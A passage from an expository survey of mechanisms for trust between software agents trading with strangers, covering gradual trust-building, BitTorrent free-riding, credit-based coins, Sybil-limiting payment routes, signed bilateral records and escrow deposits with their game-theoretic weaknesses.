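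In the dataset deal with delivery first and *δ* = 0.9, an established relationship is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to A. Cheating brings an extra 100 now, and the fresh start comes one deal later, so a new relationship has to be worth at least 100/0.9 = 111 less than an established one. One schedule that meets this condition exactly starts with a purchase of 26 per cent of the normal size, then rises to 45, 59, 70 and 78 per cent, and continues to approach full size. A never gains by cheating and starting again elsewhere at any point in this schedule.

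An honest newcomer loses the same 111, or 22 per cent of what the relationship would otherwise be worth. B also loses 22 per cent of its profit, although it was never tempted to cheat, because delivery comes first. A buyer that needs only one dataset is worst off, since it can get only about a quarter of what it wants. These losses arise because there is no record that survives a change of name. Reputation registries try to provide such a record.

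Another weakness of starting small is that once A and B have met, both would prefer to skip the small purchases and begin at full size. A single pair can do this safely as long as everyone else still starts small, because if A cheated B, it would have to start small with its next partner. If every pair skipped the small purchases, A could cheat B and begin at full size with someone else, so cheating would be profitable again.

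Ghosh and Ray's answer is that some people always cheat, which gives each pair its own reason for caution. If 40 per cent of strangers never pay, B breaks even on average by delivering a full dataset to a new buyer, since the expected gain (0.6 × 40) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 60). If the share is higher, B loses money on average and should test newcomers with something smaller. Ghosh and Ray (1995), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, draw the odd conclusion that short-sighted cheats make cooperation possible, because they make it costly to enter a new relationship. Their later paper finds that if there are enough such cheats, what is best for each pair no longer conflicts with what deters cheating overall.

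Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, reaches a similar result for two partners who are unsure about each other, choose the stakes together, and decide separately whether to betray. Only one equilibrium survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate, and in it they start small.

Human markets provide some evidence for this. Ghosh and Ray cite lenders in Pakistan who give new clients a "testing loan", and rose exporters in Kenya who had to reduce deliveries during political violence but reduced them less for long-standing customers. Unlike these traders, software agents can begin thousands of relationships at once. If B lets every newcomer have one slice on credit, a buyer with ten names can ask for ten different slices and get the whole dataset for free. B can prevent this by giving all newcomers the same slice. If B has to do new work for each customer,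 it also needs to limit its total risk on newcomers.

### Reciprocity in BitTorrent

BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing large files, is the best-known large system that relies on pairwise reciprocity between strangers. Its designer, Bram Cohen, described the method in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003). The software splits a file into pieces, and people who want the file send each other the pieces they already have. Each computer normally uploads to four others at a time and reviews its choice every ten seconds, favouring those that have recently sent it data fastest. Every thirty seconds it also picks a computer at random and uploads to it, whether or not that computer sends anything back. Without these random uploads, a newcomer with no pieces to offer could never start.

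*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moor and colleagues, 2006) describes BitThief, a program that downloads without uploading any real data. It connects to as many computers as it can, so it receives many more of the random gifts of data than a normal user would. BitThief downloaded entire files at high speeds, even when no one present had a complete copy. Refusing to deal with those who don't contribute was therefore a weak penalty, because they could always try other strangers.

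An agent can also cheat by contributing as little as possible. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues built BitTyrant, a client described in *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007). It gives each partner just enough to keep receiving data and uses the capacity it saves to win over more partners. On live networks, its median performance gain was 70 per cent for a user with a one-megabit connection. The experiments also showed that average performance could fall if everyone used such a strategy.

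BitTorrent worked very well for its users despite all this. Giving a piece to a free rider uses only some spare upload capacity, and a hash check immediately exposes a corrupted piece. In the dataset deal, by contrast, B spends 60 on the work and A may need weeks to judge it. Agents that sell cheap, checkable goods such as storage or small computations could probably tolerate free riding on BitTorrent's scale. For expensive custom work, agents have to give strangers much less relative to what a good customer is worth.

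### Credit limits between two agents

Each agent can limit how much the other can owe it, instead of relying on the other's incentives. If B gives A a limit of 20, B delivers two slices of the dataset on credit and then waits for payment. A can gain at most 20 by vanishing, and B can lose at most the 12 that those slices cost to produce. A has reason to stay honest as long as its future dealings with B are worth more than 20, which is A's profit on four further slices at 5 each.

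Unlike in a funded channel, neither agent has to lock up money in advance. Debts in opposite directions cancel out. If A owes B 20 and then does analysis worth 15 for B, A owes only 5 and can buy again. B can start with a low credit limit for A, raise it as A pays its bills, and lower it without asking anyone.

*Grassroots Bonds* (Shapiro, 2026) turns limits of this kind into a form of money. Any person or organisation can issue its own coins, which are signed promises to supply goods and services that the issuer prices in those coins. Issuers can mint as many coins as they like, but the coins have value only if someone else will accept them.

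Suppose A and B, acting for their principals, each mint 100 coins and swap them. A can then pay for the dataset with its 100 B-coins, because B has to accept its own coins. B still has the 100 A-coins from the swap and can spend them on whatever A offers. In effect, B has delivered on credit, with a limit of 100 agreed in advance. If A has nothing that B wants, B can return an A-coin and take any coin that A holds from another issuer, one for one. B can repeat this with the next issuer until it gets a coin it can use.

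The system needs no shared ledger because each issuer approves payments in its own coins. If an issuer lets someone spend the same coin twice, it leaves signed evidence. If an issuer refuses to honour its coins, others may treat them as bad debt and sell them at a discount. The system has no stronger punishment by default, but the parties can add collateral.

The bonds in the title are coins that mature on a later date, which makes interest possible. With ordinary coins, if B swapped 100 of its coins for 110 A-coins, it could immediately redeem 100 of these for its own coins and keep the other 10, without having lent A anything. A holder can't redeem bonds until they mature, so a lender has to wait for its interest.

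Shapiro gives the example of a village of 501 people in which every pair swaps 100 coins. Each villager then holds 50,000 coins issued by others, and about 25 million are in circulation, without any outside money. Each lender risks only 0.2 per cent of their credit on any one villager. But a villager who spends all 50,000 coins and then refuses to supply anything gains 50,000, or 100 from each of the other 500 people. Anyone who controlled an invented villager whom everyone accepted would gain about another 50,000.

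The design therefore relies on the villagers knowing each other, and Shapiro presents it as a way to use trust that already exists. It could suit agents whose principals already do business together and want to settle many small debts cheaply. It doesn't give two strangers a reason to make the first swap.

An AI system wrote a working implementation from Shapiro's specification. The program that manages each person's holdings has about 740 lines of code. In a demonstration, six scripted villagers traded for a simulated month. A doctor lent a farmer 20 coins in return for 24 bonds due on day 25, and a baker who wanted less exposure to the farmer sold ten of the farmer's bonds for four of a fisherman's coins. The demonstration shows that minting and swapping can produce loans, debt sales and escrow. None of the villagers defaulted or tried to cheat, so the demonstration did not test security,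 and work on a secure version is still under way.

Shapiro describes one way an issuer can cheat. When a holder wants to redeem a coin, the issuer reports which other coins it has. A dishonest issuer can move those coins to another name it controls before the holder chooses. Reserving the coins until the holder decides would prevent this, but a hostile holder could then freeze the issuer's assets by never deciding. Shapiro leaves the coins unreserved and recommends an escrow agent when the stakes are high.

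### Limiting what many false names can take

A limit for each counterparty does little against Sybil identities. If B risks 20 on each of 10,000 strangers, one party with 10,000 names can take 200,000. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system in which buyers pay first and a smart contract limits the total they can have at risk with sellers they shouldn't have trusted.

The contract keeps a map of trust between agents. A link from A to C with a capacity of 10 means A will risk 10 on C. Links can form a route, so if C trusts B, A can buy from B without knowing B. To pay, A finds a route to B with enough spare capacity on every link and submits it to the contract. The contract checks the route, sends A's money directly to B, and reserves that much capacity on each link so that no other payment can use it. A then reports how the purchase went.

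- If A is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from A to the seller, or enlarges the existing one, by the amount paid.
- If A gives neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the contract frees the capacity and adds nothing.
- If A complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good from every link on the route.

When A makes a bad purchase, it loses its money without compensation from the agents along the route, who lose some of their ability to trade through those links. The system only limits how often such purchases can happen.

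Suppose A and C are honest, and each has a link of 10 to a dishonest seller, B. B invents four more names and declares links of 1,000 between them. Every route from an honest buyer to any of B's names must cross one of the two links of 10, and every payment reserves at least its full amount there. So payments to B's names can never put more than 20 at risk at one time, counting payments still awaiting feedback and any further payments the contract could accept. Inventing more names doesn't raise this limit, because it adds links only on B's side of the map. Zhang and colleagues adapted this argument from Bazaar, a 2011 design for centrally run online marketplaces.

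New sellers join through TrustRoots, a set of agents that the contract starts with and that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A newcomer pays a nonrefundable fee and receives a link from a TrustRoot with a capacity equal to the fee. This stops a cheat from collecting free capacity under many names, but honest sellers have to pay the fee too. To sell its first dataset for 100, B would have to pay a fee of 100, which is its profit on two and a half deals. It could instead pay 10, sell a small slice, and earn more capacity from satisfied buyers. As in Ghosh and Ray's model, newcomers have to start small or bear a cost, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

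Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a map of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and on larger artificial maps. They marked some regions as dishonest and added as many as 10,000 false names. The amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links leading into the dishonest region. Under two simple reputation rules, one counting positive reviews and the other totaling the value of reviewed deals, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of names, reaching 10,000 times the starting amount.

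The proof predicts these results, and the reputation rules had no defence against false names, so the comparison somewhat favours AgentValve. The number of honest payments the system would block was harder to predict. The limits in the table are the maximum number of links in one path and the maximum number of paths over which a buyer can split a payment.

| Limits | Payments accepted, Ethereum map | Payments accepted, artificial map of 8,192 agents |
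|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 1 path | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links, 4 paths | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links, 8 paths | 50% | 100% |

On the Ethereum map, 44 per cent of the payments were impossible whatever the limits, because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. The payments were no larger than about $12. Results were much better on the artificial map because each agent had six links with plenty of capacity, but it is unknown whether a real market would develop that way. Today, a system like this would turn away at least half of the honest payments between randomly chosen agents.

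In the Ethereum data, 87 per cent of the transfers were between parties that had dealt before, although some of these may have been between accounts with the same owner. Regular customers have an easier time because, after a few good purchases, A has a direct link to B and needs no one else. Accepting such a payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in ledger fees at the Ethereum prices that Zhang and colleagues used, about three times as much as a standard token transfer. That is reasonable for a $100 dataset but high for the average x402 payment of $0.32, where a cheaper ledger would help.

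Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by complaining about good purchases, which destroys capacity that honest agents need. To reach honest agents' links, however, a dishonest buyer normally first has to buy from honest sellers and report satisfaction, which gives it a link of its own to use up. Zhang and colleagues prove that if paths have at most *H* links, the capacity it destroys is at most *H* − 1 times what it has paid honest sellers. The attack reached the full factor of 15 in an artificial worst case with 16 links, while on the Ethereum map the average peaked at 3.6. The attacker's real cost may be lower than these figures suggest, because it receives goods for its money and may get a refund. A buyer can also tie up capacity without complaining, by letting the deadline pass and then reserving the same route again.

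AgentValve removes the marketplace operator, but it still requires a ledger, honest TrustRoots and a public map of who trusts whom. Its guarantee covers only what is at risk at any one moment, so total losses can keep growing. B can sell honestly for a while, build up a large capacity from satisfied buyers, and then cheat them all at once. B can also sell data whose faults take a long time to show. If A hasn't complained by the deadline, the contract restores the capacity, and B can sell the same bad data again.

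## Signed records that both agents hold

A cheated buyer can stop dealing with the seller without any evidence, but needs evidence to get a court or the seller's other customers to act. Usually the buyer has only a private log. If buyer A's log records a payment and no file, while seller B's log records a file sent on time, an outsider can't tell which log is false. Several recent designs replace the two logs with signed statements and give each agent a copy of what the other signed.

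Two of these designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Both are individual submissions without the status of a standard, and each version expires within six months.

### Four moves

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, sets out an exchange between an agent that requests an action and an agent that performs it. If A orders the dataset from B, the exchange goes like this:

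1. **Request.** A signs a statement that names B, contains a hash of the order and its terms, and gives the time, a random number for one-time use and a period of validity. A can't later deny having placed the order or claim that the terms were different.
2. **Check.** B verifies who A is and tests the order against fixed rules, such as a minimum price or a ban on selling personal data. B has to do this at the point where the action would take effect, here just before its system releases the file.
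3. **Account.** B signs a statement of what it did, the result of each rule and the hash of A's request. The possible outcomes include executing the order, denying it and escalating it to a human.
4. **Acknowledgment.** Each agent signs a receipt for the other's statement.

Businesses have long exchanged signed receipts for electronic messages. Those receipts prove that a message arrived, but not what the recipient did about it.

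B's account must include a hash of its whole rule set and a result (pass, fail or not evaluated) for every rule. This stops B from leaving out a failed check or claiming later that other rules applied. But B writes the rules, so passing every rule may only mean that the rules were easy to pass.

B may sign only one account for each request. If it signs two that conflict, A can prove the breach with B's signatures, and nobody has to decide whom to believe. Signed records are most convincing when an agent has contradicted itself in this way.

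A refusal counts as a completed exchange. If B refuses to sell because A's intended use breaks a rule, B can show an auditor that it enforced the rule, and A can show that it asked and got an answer. Refused requests may also count against A, since every seller that refused has signed proof of what A requested.

### What A and B can prove

The records help most in disputes about terms and much less in disputes about events outside the agents' messages.

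| What happened | What A can prove | What B can prove |
|---|---|---|
| B sends the file, and both acknowledge | B reported success and recorded the file's hash | A ordered on these terms and received B's report |
| B refuses, and both acknowledge | B refused and cited a certain rule | A ordered and knew of the refusal |
| B sends a worthless file and reports success | Which file B sent, if B recorded its hash | A ordered and received B's report |
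| B sends nothing but reports success | B reported success | A ordered and received B's report |
| B takes the payment and signs nothing | A signed an order and paid | A ordered on these terms |

When B states that it delivered a file and A acknowledges the statement, the signed records can be the same whether or not B delivered the file. The acknowledgment shows only that A received the statement, not that A agrees with it. A can add a signed objection, but an outsider then has two contradictory statements and no way to choose between them. A signed receipt for the file itself would settle whether B delivered it, but A may not be willing to give one.

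Even honest agents can sign false accounts. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) defines the format of the individual records. SCITT is an IETF design for public logs of signed statements. The format distinguishes an action that an agent only sent off from one whose result it observed. But an observed result means only that the agent received a response and recorded it. If an attacker on the network forges a message saying that the file arrived, B will honestly record a delivery that never happened.

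The last row of the table shows another weakness. B signs nothing until it has acted or refused, so the exchange contains no promise from B. If A pays in advance and B goes silent, A has no statement from B. The agents could fix this by doing the four moves twice, first for B's acceptance of the order and then for the delivery.

### The missing last signature

One agent always signs last, and rearranging the messages doesn't help because two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair swap. A can read B's account, refuse to acknowledge it, and later claim it never arrived. B can keep A's signed order without replying. The order's validity period limits what B gains by waiting. If the order lapses after ten minutes, B can't wait a month for the market price to fall before filling it.

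Mih defines three labels for incomplete exchanges. A marks its request "delivery unconfirmed" if A doesn't know whether B received it, "counterparty timeout" if B received it but didn't sign in time, and "countersign refused" if B explicitly declined to sign. All three are weaker evidence than a signed refusal of the order itself.

A can also anchor its half of the record by registering it in a public transparency log. The log's operator only adds entries, and returns a signed receipt proving that A's entry is included. The operator also computes a single hash that depends on every entry. If the operator deletes an entry or shows different people different versions of the log, anyone comparing these hashes can notice. Anchoring therefore proves that A's request existed by a certain time, so A can't invent it after a dispute begins.

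But A can anchor a request that it never sent. The log would then contain a correctly signed and dated entry that makes B appear to have ignored the request. According to Mih, an anchored record with a timeout label is evidence that the other side failed to complete the exchange. This is true only if someone other than A can confirm that the request was delivered. Mih allows for an optional relay, which stores and forwards messages and must anchor its delivery receipts in a log. A silent B won't countersign such a receipt, so an outsider has to trust the relay. Anyone can run a relay, so it might belong to A.

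The record format has three grades for this kind of evidence. At the lowest, the record contains only one side's statement. At the middle grade, the counterparty has acknowledged receipt, and at the highest, both sides have signed something substantive. Software can determine the grade from the record alone, but it checks only for a properly formed hash of the counterparty's statement and a flag marking that statement as substantive, so a made-up hash would pass. Before relying on the highest grade, an outsider has to obtain the counterparty's statement and verify the signature.

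Anchoring also reduces privacy. It can reveal that A buys from B, and neither agent can withdraw an entry afterwards. Publishing only a hash doesn't always hide the content, because anyone can hash every plausible price and see which one matches. Mih advises mixing a secret value into the content before hashing it.

The July draft doesn't specify how to encode the four messages, so two companies couldn't build compatible software from it alone. By November, Mih's company, Action State Group, had released early versions of programs in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust that check individual records, and was running a public log. All the implementations Mih lists come from the company, and none implements the four-move exchange.

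### Peers as witnesses

Tamper-evident logs that peers check go back at least to *PeerReview* (2007), a system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel. Each computer in the network logs every message it sends and receives. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would change all the hashes after it. With every message, the computer sends a signed copy of its latest hash, which commits it to its log up to that point.

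Other computers serve as witnesses for a computer that keeps a log. They compare its signed hashes to check whether it has shown different histories to different peers. They also run a correct copy of its program on the logged inputs and check that the copy produces the logged outputs. If the outputs differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault that anyone can verify.

PeerReview handles missing acknowledgments more carefully. If B doesn't acknowledge a message, A gives the message to B's witnesses, who then demand an answer themselves. Until B answers, which it can do at any time, the witnesses treat B as suspected but not proven faulty, because the network may just be slow. This also covers the case where A never sent the request, since the witnesses deliver it themselves. But the witnesses are third parties, and at least one of B's witnesses must be honest for the checks to work.

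Rerunning the program is harder when B is a language-model agent. B would have to log every random choice and let its witnesses run the model, which few owners would accept. The fixed rules in Mih's exchange are much easier to check. If B discloses the inputs, anyone can confirm that an order for 100 passes a rule requiring at least 80. The check shows that B applied its rule correctly, but not that B behaved well in other respects.

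### Putting the promise on record

*Identity Accord Protocol* (Morrison, 2026) covers the contract rather than its performance. The two parties sign a single file that contains the contract text, their names, the governing law, and a record of each signatory's authority. The file is a draft until both have signed. The format is mainly intended for mutual non-disclosure agreements, but it also allows a statement of work, which would suit an order for a dataset.

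Anyone who receives the file can check it without asking A or B for help:

1. Recompute the hash of the contract and compare it with the one in the file.
2. Look up each party's public key through its internet domain, then check both signatures and both grants of authority.
3. Confirm that the hash appears in at least two independent places, such as a party's own append-only log and a public blockchain.
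4. Look in both parties' logs for a revocation, and check that the contract hasn't expired.

No central registry holds the contract, and these checks work even if Morrison's own servers are offline. They do depend on the domain name system, which is a shared registry of internet names, though not of agents or agreements.

The weak point is the parties' legal identity, because no check compares the legal names and company numbers in the file with an outside source. B could buy a new domain, enter the name and number of a respected data company, sign with its own key, and pass every check. Morrison expects the other party to confirm the identity separately, for instance through an existing business relationship or by searching a company register. The revision that Morrison and Whiteside (2026) published a week later under the same title does not solve the problem.

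Agents also can't yet sign these contracts. An agent may propose terms and help with drafting, but an authorised officer has to sign with their own key. Morrison plans to let officers delegate signing to agents in a later version. For now the protocol is better suited to a general agreement that two companies sign once, with their agents then placing individual orders under it. Either company can revoke the agreement at any time, so the two should specify in it what happens to money already paid.

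The IETF's website lists Morrison's protocol as an individual draft. In August, the reference implementation was still in development, and the first signings were to be private.

### Tying each check to the terms it covered

A valid signature can still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose B offers the dataset for 100 with permission to use it commercially, and A's compliance agent approves. B then revises the offer to allow only research use, and A's purchasing agent accepts. The approval and acceptance in the records are both genuine, but the compliance agent never approved the terms that the purchasing agent accepted.

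*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) uses the example of an airline that needs hotel rooms for stranded passengers. In the paper's design, every approval and acceptance includes a hash of the exact offer it refers to. If the offer changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the earlier approval, so that approval doesn't carry over to the new offer.

The design also connects the signatures to money and stock. The airline sets aside the full price before it accepts an offer. The hotel then either allocates the rooms and signs a confirmation, or signs a closure that prevents it from confirming that offer later. In one example, the airline books 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each and reserves 72,000 dirhams. If the hotel's deadline passes without a reply, the airline still can't release the money without a signed closure, because a confirmation may already be on its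 way.

This keeps the airline from spending the same money twice, but it also lets a seller freeze a buyer's budget by not responding. In the dataset deal, A's 100 could stay reserved indefinitely. Eberhardt and Habiba used a small computer model with two deals to compare their rules with letting the buyer release its money at the deadline. Under their rules, the model could not reach any state that exceeded the budget. When the buyer could release its money at the deadline, the model reached a state in which the seller had confirmed a booking but the buyer no longer had money reserved for it.

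Eberhardt and Habiba also examined whether a larger shared record would help when the airline negotiates with three competing hotels. Since no hotel may see another's terms, each can read only its own exchange with the airline, which a signed two-party record would already give it. A larger shared record might still help departments within the airline, or companies that cooperate on one deal, but Eberhardt and Habiba didn't measure either benefit.

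The software for exchanging messages runs in a test environment with a single operator. The parts that would check authority and reserve money exist only as a specification. An organisation that runs its own copy of those parts could still sign false statements or refuse to perform.

### Whose key is it?

Each of these records proves that whoever holds a certain key signed certain words. To make the key's owner answer for those words, someone has to establish who the owner is and that the agent had authority to act for it. Mih's exchange needs no intermediary to carry messages, but each party must have a credential from an authority that the other accepts, such as a certificate authority or a registry. Mih leaves the choice of authority to the parties, and two strangers may have none in common. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes the usual situation, in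 which one organisation has to judge authority issued under another's system without a prior agreement about the interaction.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a common authority for all agents, the Global Agent Registry (GAR), which works much like the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. Every agent has an identity card, signed by the GAR, that contains its public key and the upper limit on what it may ever do. The GAR also enrols developers, checks the login of the agent's human operator with a provider such as Google or GitHub, and keeps a list of cards that are no longer valid.

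In InterSAGE's direct mode, two agents verify each other without a service between them, but each still checks the other's card with the registry. Zou and colleagues call this mode fully decentralised, with no trusted intermediary, although the security analysis assumes that the registry is honest. Anyone who stole the registry's main key could issue convincing cards for agents that don't exist. Several organisations could run the registry together, or it could use a public ledger, so that the agents don't have to trust a single operator.

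The handshake, as Zou and colleagues describe it, also has two problems. Each agent signs a random number that it chose itself. Normally each signs a number chosen by the other, which proves that the signature is new rather than replayed from an earlier conversation. The agents also derive their shared secret from values they have just sent each other, so an eavesdropper could compute it too unless something else encrypts the connection. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves detailed proofs, performance tests and reports of real use to later publications, which may correct these problems.

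After the handshake, a protected component called the kernel signs a log of everything the agent does. The agent's software can't read the signing key, so an attacker who takes over the language model can't rewrite past entries. But the log is less convincing if B's owner controls the kernel and is cheating. The owner could keep two logs and show A the more favorable one, a trick that PeerReview's witnesses look for.

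| Design | What connects a key to an owner | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mih's exchange | A credential from an authority both sides accept | The authority is careless, or the agents have none in common |
| Identity Accord | A domain name and the owner's own statement | B copies another company's details |
| InterSAGE | The Global Agent Registry | The registry makes mistakes, or someone steals its key |
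| Eberhardt and Habiba's design | An agreement between the organisations beforehand | Strangers have no such agreement |

How much A needs to know about B's owner depends on the penalty. If A's only threat is to stop buying, A only needs to recognise B's key next time. Mih doesn't accept a remembered key as proof of identity, because the key doesn't show which organisation holds it, but recognising the key is enough to continue a relationship. If B has locked up a deposit, A needs to know that B's key controls the money, and B's legal name matters little. To go to court, A needs to identify a person or company. Agents can therefore sometimes do without an identity registry, but then they can't rely on the courts.

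### Proof without a penalty

Suppose B takes A's 100, sends nothing, and signs two conflicting accounts of what happened. A can prove the breach to anyone, but B still has the money. In the inequality *p* × *L* > *g*, the records raise *p*, the chance of proving a breach, to almost 1. But if B has nothing to lose, *L* is zero and B still gains by cheating.

A court could impose a loss, but few people would sue a stranger over 100, and nobody would sue over an average x402 payment of 32 cents. Other buyers could refuse to deal with B if they see the records and B keeps the same identity.

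Better evidence allows a smaller deposit, because a higher *p* means that a smaller *L* is enough. If the records make proof almost certain, B has to deposit only about half as much as it would if A could prove the breach half the time. This doesn't apply when B delivers a worthless file on time, because the records can't show that the file is worthless.

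## Deposits that both agents can lose

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains that a corporation's legal right to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, which lets it borrow money or deal with people it might harm. Courts rarely help with a deal worth 100, so A and B need another way to make their promises believable, such as a deposit from each.

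### Hostages

Rulers with no court above them used to exchange hostages, such as their own children, so that each had a reason to keep the peace. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade, where hostages can protect a party that makes an investment it can't easily reverse. B makes such an investment if it spends the 60 building a dataset that only A can use, because B can't sell the dataset to anyone else if A cancels. A deposit of 60 from A, payable to B on cancellation, would cover that loss.

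*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) reviews the game theory. A hostage, here the deposit, works if the giver values it at more than the gain from cheating, which is 60 for B if A pays first. The deposit also has an upper limit if honest deals can fail by accident. Suppose one honest delivery in ten fails a check, and B then loses both the payment and the deposit. B's expected profit is 30 minus a tenth of the deposit, so B will refuse to deposit more than 300.

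The receiver of a hostage can't be sure how much the giver values it. Schelling's king may be unable to convince his rival that he likes his daughter. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells the story of John Marshall, a 12th-century English baron who gave King Stephen his second son as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle. Marshall prepared for a siege instead, and answered Stephen's threats by saying he could have more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy.

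The receiver may also want to keep the hostage. Friedman notes that a seller who holds a buyer's cash deposit has a new reason to break the deal and keep the cash. A hostage that is useless to the seller avoids this temptation. A smart contract can also avoid it by holding the money where neither side can take it. But a smart contract doesn't solve Stephen's problem, which was that he didn't want to carry out his threat.

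### A threat that costs too much to carry out

In the simplest design, both agents lock up deposits, and the contract releases them only if both confirm that the deal went well. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) traces this design to BitHalo, which David Zimbeck described in 2014, and to the online marketplace BitBay. Neither system has any other way to resolve a dispute.

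Suppose A and B each deposit 50, and A also pays the price of 100 into the contract. If A confirms the delivery, B gets the price and both get their deposits back. If A refuses, the contract destroys all 200.

| B sends | A's response | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data | Confirms | 50 | 40 |
| Good data | Refuses | 0 | −110 |
| Worthless data | Confirms | −100 | 100 |
| Worthless data | Refuses | −150 | −50 |

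A now does better by confirming a good delivery, so it can no longer profit by taking the data without paying. But A also does better by confirming a worthless delivery, because it at least gets its deposit back. B can predict this, so it sends worthless data and gains 100 instead of 40. A can predict that B will do this, so it won't make the deal.

A larger deposit from A makes the problem worse, because A loses its deposit by refusing. If A deposited nothing, it would lose 100 whether or not it confirmed, and might refuse out of annoyance. A larger deposit from B helps if B thinks A might refuse. With a deposit of 50, B does better by delivering good data if it expects A to refuse bad data more than 40 per cent of the time. With a deposit of 500, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

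So the design works best when the seller's deposit is large, the buyer's is tiny, and the buyer is known for refusing bad goods. But this also lets the buyer ruin an honest seller at almost no cost to itself.

### Letting the contract check the file

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari avoid relying on A's threat by having the contract check the goods. They assume that the product is a digital file, or a key that unlocks something, and that the buyer already knows its hash. With deposits of 50, the sale goes as follows:

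1. B publishes a contract that states the price, the file's hash and an identification number for the sale. B locks its deposit in the contract.
2. A locks the price and its own deposit, 150 in total.
3. B signs the file together with the identification number, encrypts the package so that only A can open it, and sends it to A outside the ledger.
4. A opens the package and compares the file's hash with the one in the contract. A then either confirms or complains. To complain, A sends the contract the package with B's signature.
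5. If A confirms, the contract pays B and returns both deposits. If A complains, the contract checks the package itself.

The result of a complaint depends on what A submits:

| What A submits | What the contract does |
|---|---|
| The wrong file, signed by B | Refunds A in full and takes B's deposit |
| The right file, signed by B | Pays B the price and takes A's deposit |
| Something it can't decrypt | Destroys the price and both deposits |

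If A doesn't respond at all, everything stays locked permanently.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari work backwards from the last move to find out what rational agents will do. If A has received the right file, it gains 50 by confirming and nothing by complaining falsely or staying silent. If B signed the wrong file, A loses 100 by confirming and nothing by complaining, so it complains and B loses its deposit. B therefore sends the right file. They conclude that honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that neither agent could improve on at any stage. According to their proof, this holds for any deposit above zero.

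However, the game tree leaves out one of A's options. Suppose B sends a meaningless string, or nothing. A has no signed package to submit, and the contract can't distinguish a meaningless string sent by B from one that A made up. A loses 150 if it complains, because the contract destroys everything, but only 100 if it confirms. So a rational A would confirm, as in the simpler design, although Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari assume that it complains.

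A fraudster could therefore copy the hash of a well-known file, publish a contract, send gibberish and collect 100. To prevent this, the contract would need some evidence of what B sent.

The assumption that A knows the hash is also restrictive. It suits copies of an existing file, but if A orders a new dataset, there is no hash to agree on beforehand. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say that if the buyer can't verify the goods, the problem is much harder and perhaps impossible to solve without a trusted third party. They also expect that decrypting files on the ledger might cost too much in practice, in which case both agents would have to trust an outside service to do it.

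### A penalty for confirming too easily

*FileBounty* (Janin, Qin and colleagues, 2020) is a protocol for buying a file piece by piece. It again assumes that the buyer knows the file's hash, perhaps from a torrent website or the malware database VirusTotal. The protocol gives the buyer a reason not to confirm a delivery that never arrived.

B sends the pieces in reverse order so that A can check each one as it arrives. Hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file in blocks, combining the result so far with the next block at each step. B sends the last piece together with the intermediate result from just before it. A runs the remaining steps and checks that they produce the known hash. A then checks the next piece against that intermediate result in the same way, and so on back to the start of the file. A signs an acknowledgement for each piece. B submits the final acknowledgement to the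 contract, which pays B and returns both deposits.

If a piece doesn't arrive, A can report B. B then has 24 hours by default to prove that it has the last 64 bytes of that piece. It can publish the bytes or give the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal them. A fraudster with only a copied hash can't do either, and loses its deposit. But having the piece doesn't prove that B sent it. If B succeeds, both agents lose their deposits and the contract divides the price according to how far the transfer had gone.

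This rule alone would let B withhold a piece and wait for A to acknowledge it anyway, since A wants its deposit back. So Janin and colleagues added a rule that lets B report A for acknowledging a piece that B never sent. A then has to prove that it has the piece. If it can't, B receives the price and both deposits. A therefore won't acknowledge a piece it hasn't received, and B has to send the piece to get its own deposit back.

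The rule creates a risk for honest buyers. If A receives everything but is offline for more than 24 hours when B reports it, the contract cannot distinguish A from a buyer that never received the piece. Janin and colleagues assume that both agents can watch the contract and respond in time.

The size of the deposits depends on what each side could gain by stopping early. Suppose the file has ten pieces, and being its only owner is worth 60 to B. B sends nine pieces and withholds the tenth, without which A can't open the file. After a dispute, B has 90 in payment and is still the file's only owner, for a total value of 150. If B completes the sale, it has 100 plus its returned deposit. A deposit of more than 50 is therefore enough to make B finish.

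Janin and colleagues prove a more general result, again by working backwards from the last piece. If A files a false report, it can recover at most the price, and it loses its deposit. If B withholds a piece, it can keep at most the price plus the value of exclusivity. That value is no more than the price, or B wouldn't be selling. So deposits equal to the price are enough, however the file's value is spread across the pieces. For the dataset, A would lock up 200 in total and B 100.

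Buying from several sellers at once can require much larger deposits in total. If ten sellers each provide a tenth of a file that is useless unless complete, any one of them could make it worthless by withholding their part. Each may therefore need to deposit the full price of the file, so a file priced at 100 would require 1,000 in seller deposits.

The proof does not cover buyers that already have the file, and it assumes that each agent knows how much the other could gain. In the implementation, an undisputed sale took three ledger transactions, each costing around $0.09 or less at 2020 prices. Proving possession in a dispute cost $0.22 if the seller published the bytes and $1.01 if it kept them secret.

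### Blackmail over locked money

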